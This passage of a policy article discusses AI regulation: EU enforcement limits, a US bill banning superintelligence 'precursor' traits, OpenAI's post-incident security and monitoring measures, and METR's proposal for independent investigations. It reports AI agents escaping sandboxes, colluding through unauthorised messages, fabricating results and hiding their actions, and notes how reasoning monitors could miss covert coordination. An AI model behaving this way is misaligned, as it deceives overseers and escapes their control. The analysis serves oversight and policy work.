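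What the Commission could do if it won is also disputed. The Act lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is more than Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, suggested when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest power. But the broader power is of little use here, because withdrawing a research prototype that was never on sale would change nothing.

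The dispute exposes a weakness in rules that begin when a product reaches the market, because, as Lagodinsky said, the risk "materializes with technological availability". A rule on connections could apply whether or not a model had reached the market. For example, any company that lets agents run code on a network with shared services might have to isolate those services, log the agents' traffic and report any crossing. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI in May 2026, whatever the legal status of its models. It would also require regulators to inspect companies' internal networks, which is more intrusive than reading a report about a finished model.

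### A ban on the ingredients of superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

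*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

The most unusual part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside or outside a company.

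The bill therefore regulates individual capabilities to prevent superintelligence. In Spera's terms, if every route to superintelligence needs a certain capability, banning that capability blocks every route. Regulators would not have to predict which combinations of capabilities would be dangerous. The ban would also apply to research models, so it would avoid the gap left by Europe's research exemption.

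A rule that forbids a part also forbids it in every harmless combination. The ability to hack, for example, is useful to people who defend computers. Reason adds that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can automate research and circumvent restrictions, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Supporters might accept that, because they want a pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

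Vagueness is a harder problem for its supporters. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Nuclear safeguards also control ingredients, but those ingredients can be measured. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which somebody might make a bomb, and there is no comparable unit for accelerating research.

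A ban on traits might also miss an assembled system. Suppose ten companies each run an agent that handles one part of AI research, such as writing code or designing experiments. None of the agents could automate the research alone, but together they might. Whether the bill would apply depends on whether a court would treat ten connected agents with ten owners as one "system". The sponsors' summary comes somewhat closer to the assembly threat model because it defines superintelligence to include systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level.

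The bill has little chance of passing soon. Cappelletti notes that the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree on much milder rules and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Reason notes that the original bill uses that term once and never defines it. More moderate ideas are also being discussed. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, says that Google DeepMind's chief executive called for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI and that the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator.

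### OpenAI's repairs and METR's proposal

While lawmakers argued, OpenAI changed its own systems. The four parts of its plan are security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. They include measures against both a capable agent that escapes and danger assembled from components.

| Measure | Threat model it mainly serves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running high-risk code in sandboxes based on virtual machines | Escape | Strengthens the boundary around each agent |
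| Two separate layers of network control, with a short list of approved destinations | Escape | One software flaw should no longer open the way to the internet |
| Stricter alignment standards, including for experimental models | Escape | Changes what each agent tends to do |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services | Assembly | Removes places where isolated agents could meet |
| Testing software, services and settings across the whole environment | Assembly | Finds gaps that tests of individual systems would miss |
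| The same basic monitoring in every research environment | Assembly | Lets staff connect signs that appear in different places |
| Automated reading of agents' written reasoning | Both | Can reveal one agent's plan or a pattern across many |
| A switch that halts runs by type of agent or task | Both | Stops one agent or a whole group |

OpenAI now wants to apply stricter alignment standards wherever its most capable models run, including unfinished experimental versions that only its researchers use. A release gate does not cover this internal use.

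The new response rule may matter as much as any of the technical barriers because it makes pausing the default. When a severe alert arrives, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, responders let the test continue because they decided they had no reason to stop it.

OpenAI gives deception, reward hacking, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards as examples of what the reasoning monitors look for. The examples don't include unauthorised messages between agents, although such messages made the attack possible. The company does plan separate remedies for each kind of misalignment it observed. A monitor might catch a conspiracy if the agents discuss a bad plan, but agents can pass each other useful information without any of them writing down such a plan. Several of the measures, including the emergency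 switch, were still in development when OpenAI described them.

A company can only fix the causes it has identified. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for AI companies to log every serious case of agents acting against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at four major developers, including sandbox escapes, fabricated results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

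METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved in an incident, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove it.

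This requires extensive access. Outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues met only part of this standard. Its biggest gap is the role of training, which matters for choosing rules. Rules for developers should come first if training taught the agents to collaborate in secret, but rules about shared services matter more if almost any capable agents would have done the same with a shared place to write. OpenAI's review of its own training records suggests that training was the cause, but outsiders have not checked it, and both explanations could be partly true.

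### Blind thresholds and scattered duties

Supporters of the assembly threat model object that thresholds for models miss combinations. This can happen, as in the compute example and the invoice fraud, which a model far below any legal threshold could carry out. Defenders of thresholds can reply that laws on advanced AI are meant to prevent catastrophes, not €5,000 thefts. They can add that a network of weak agents will rarely cause a catastrophe, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few companies whose models could. This reply is strong as long as the most dangerous systems depend on the most capable models, but it would be weaker if patchwork AGI emerged from cheaper ones.

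Developers can also adapt thresholds to combinations by testing a model with good tools and in well-funded teams, and by leaving the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested. These measures account for extra skill better than for extra access, because a developer cannot learn from a safety buffer that one customer has given its assistant three permissions that should not go together.

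Rules on connections have the opposite problem, because they apply to far more people. Suppose a company with 200 assistants changes each one's permissions three times a month, and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change. The reviews would take 150 hours a month, which is nearly a full-time job. Small firms might skip them or approve everything. An automatic check for forbidden combinations would reduce this work, because people would review only the changes it flags. Registries such as ClawHub could run the same check once for all their users, although it would miss permissions that a company had set up elsewhere.

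Shared responsibility is harder to fix than cost. Suppose five companies supply parts of a system and each could notice a dangerous connection. If each expects the others to check and so catches it only 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one will catch it, assuming their checks are independent. One company with a clear duty to check and a 90% success rate would do better. Even two parties can fail this way, as Anthropic and its test supplier did.

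Lawmakers could make whoever adds a connection responsible for checking what it makes possible. In the office, this would be the administrator who granted the right to pay bills. The rule is clear, but it puts the duty on someone who may know little about the model. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. The administrator could use that information only if it reached the office and was still accurate after Tuesday's update.
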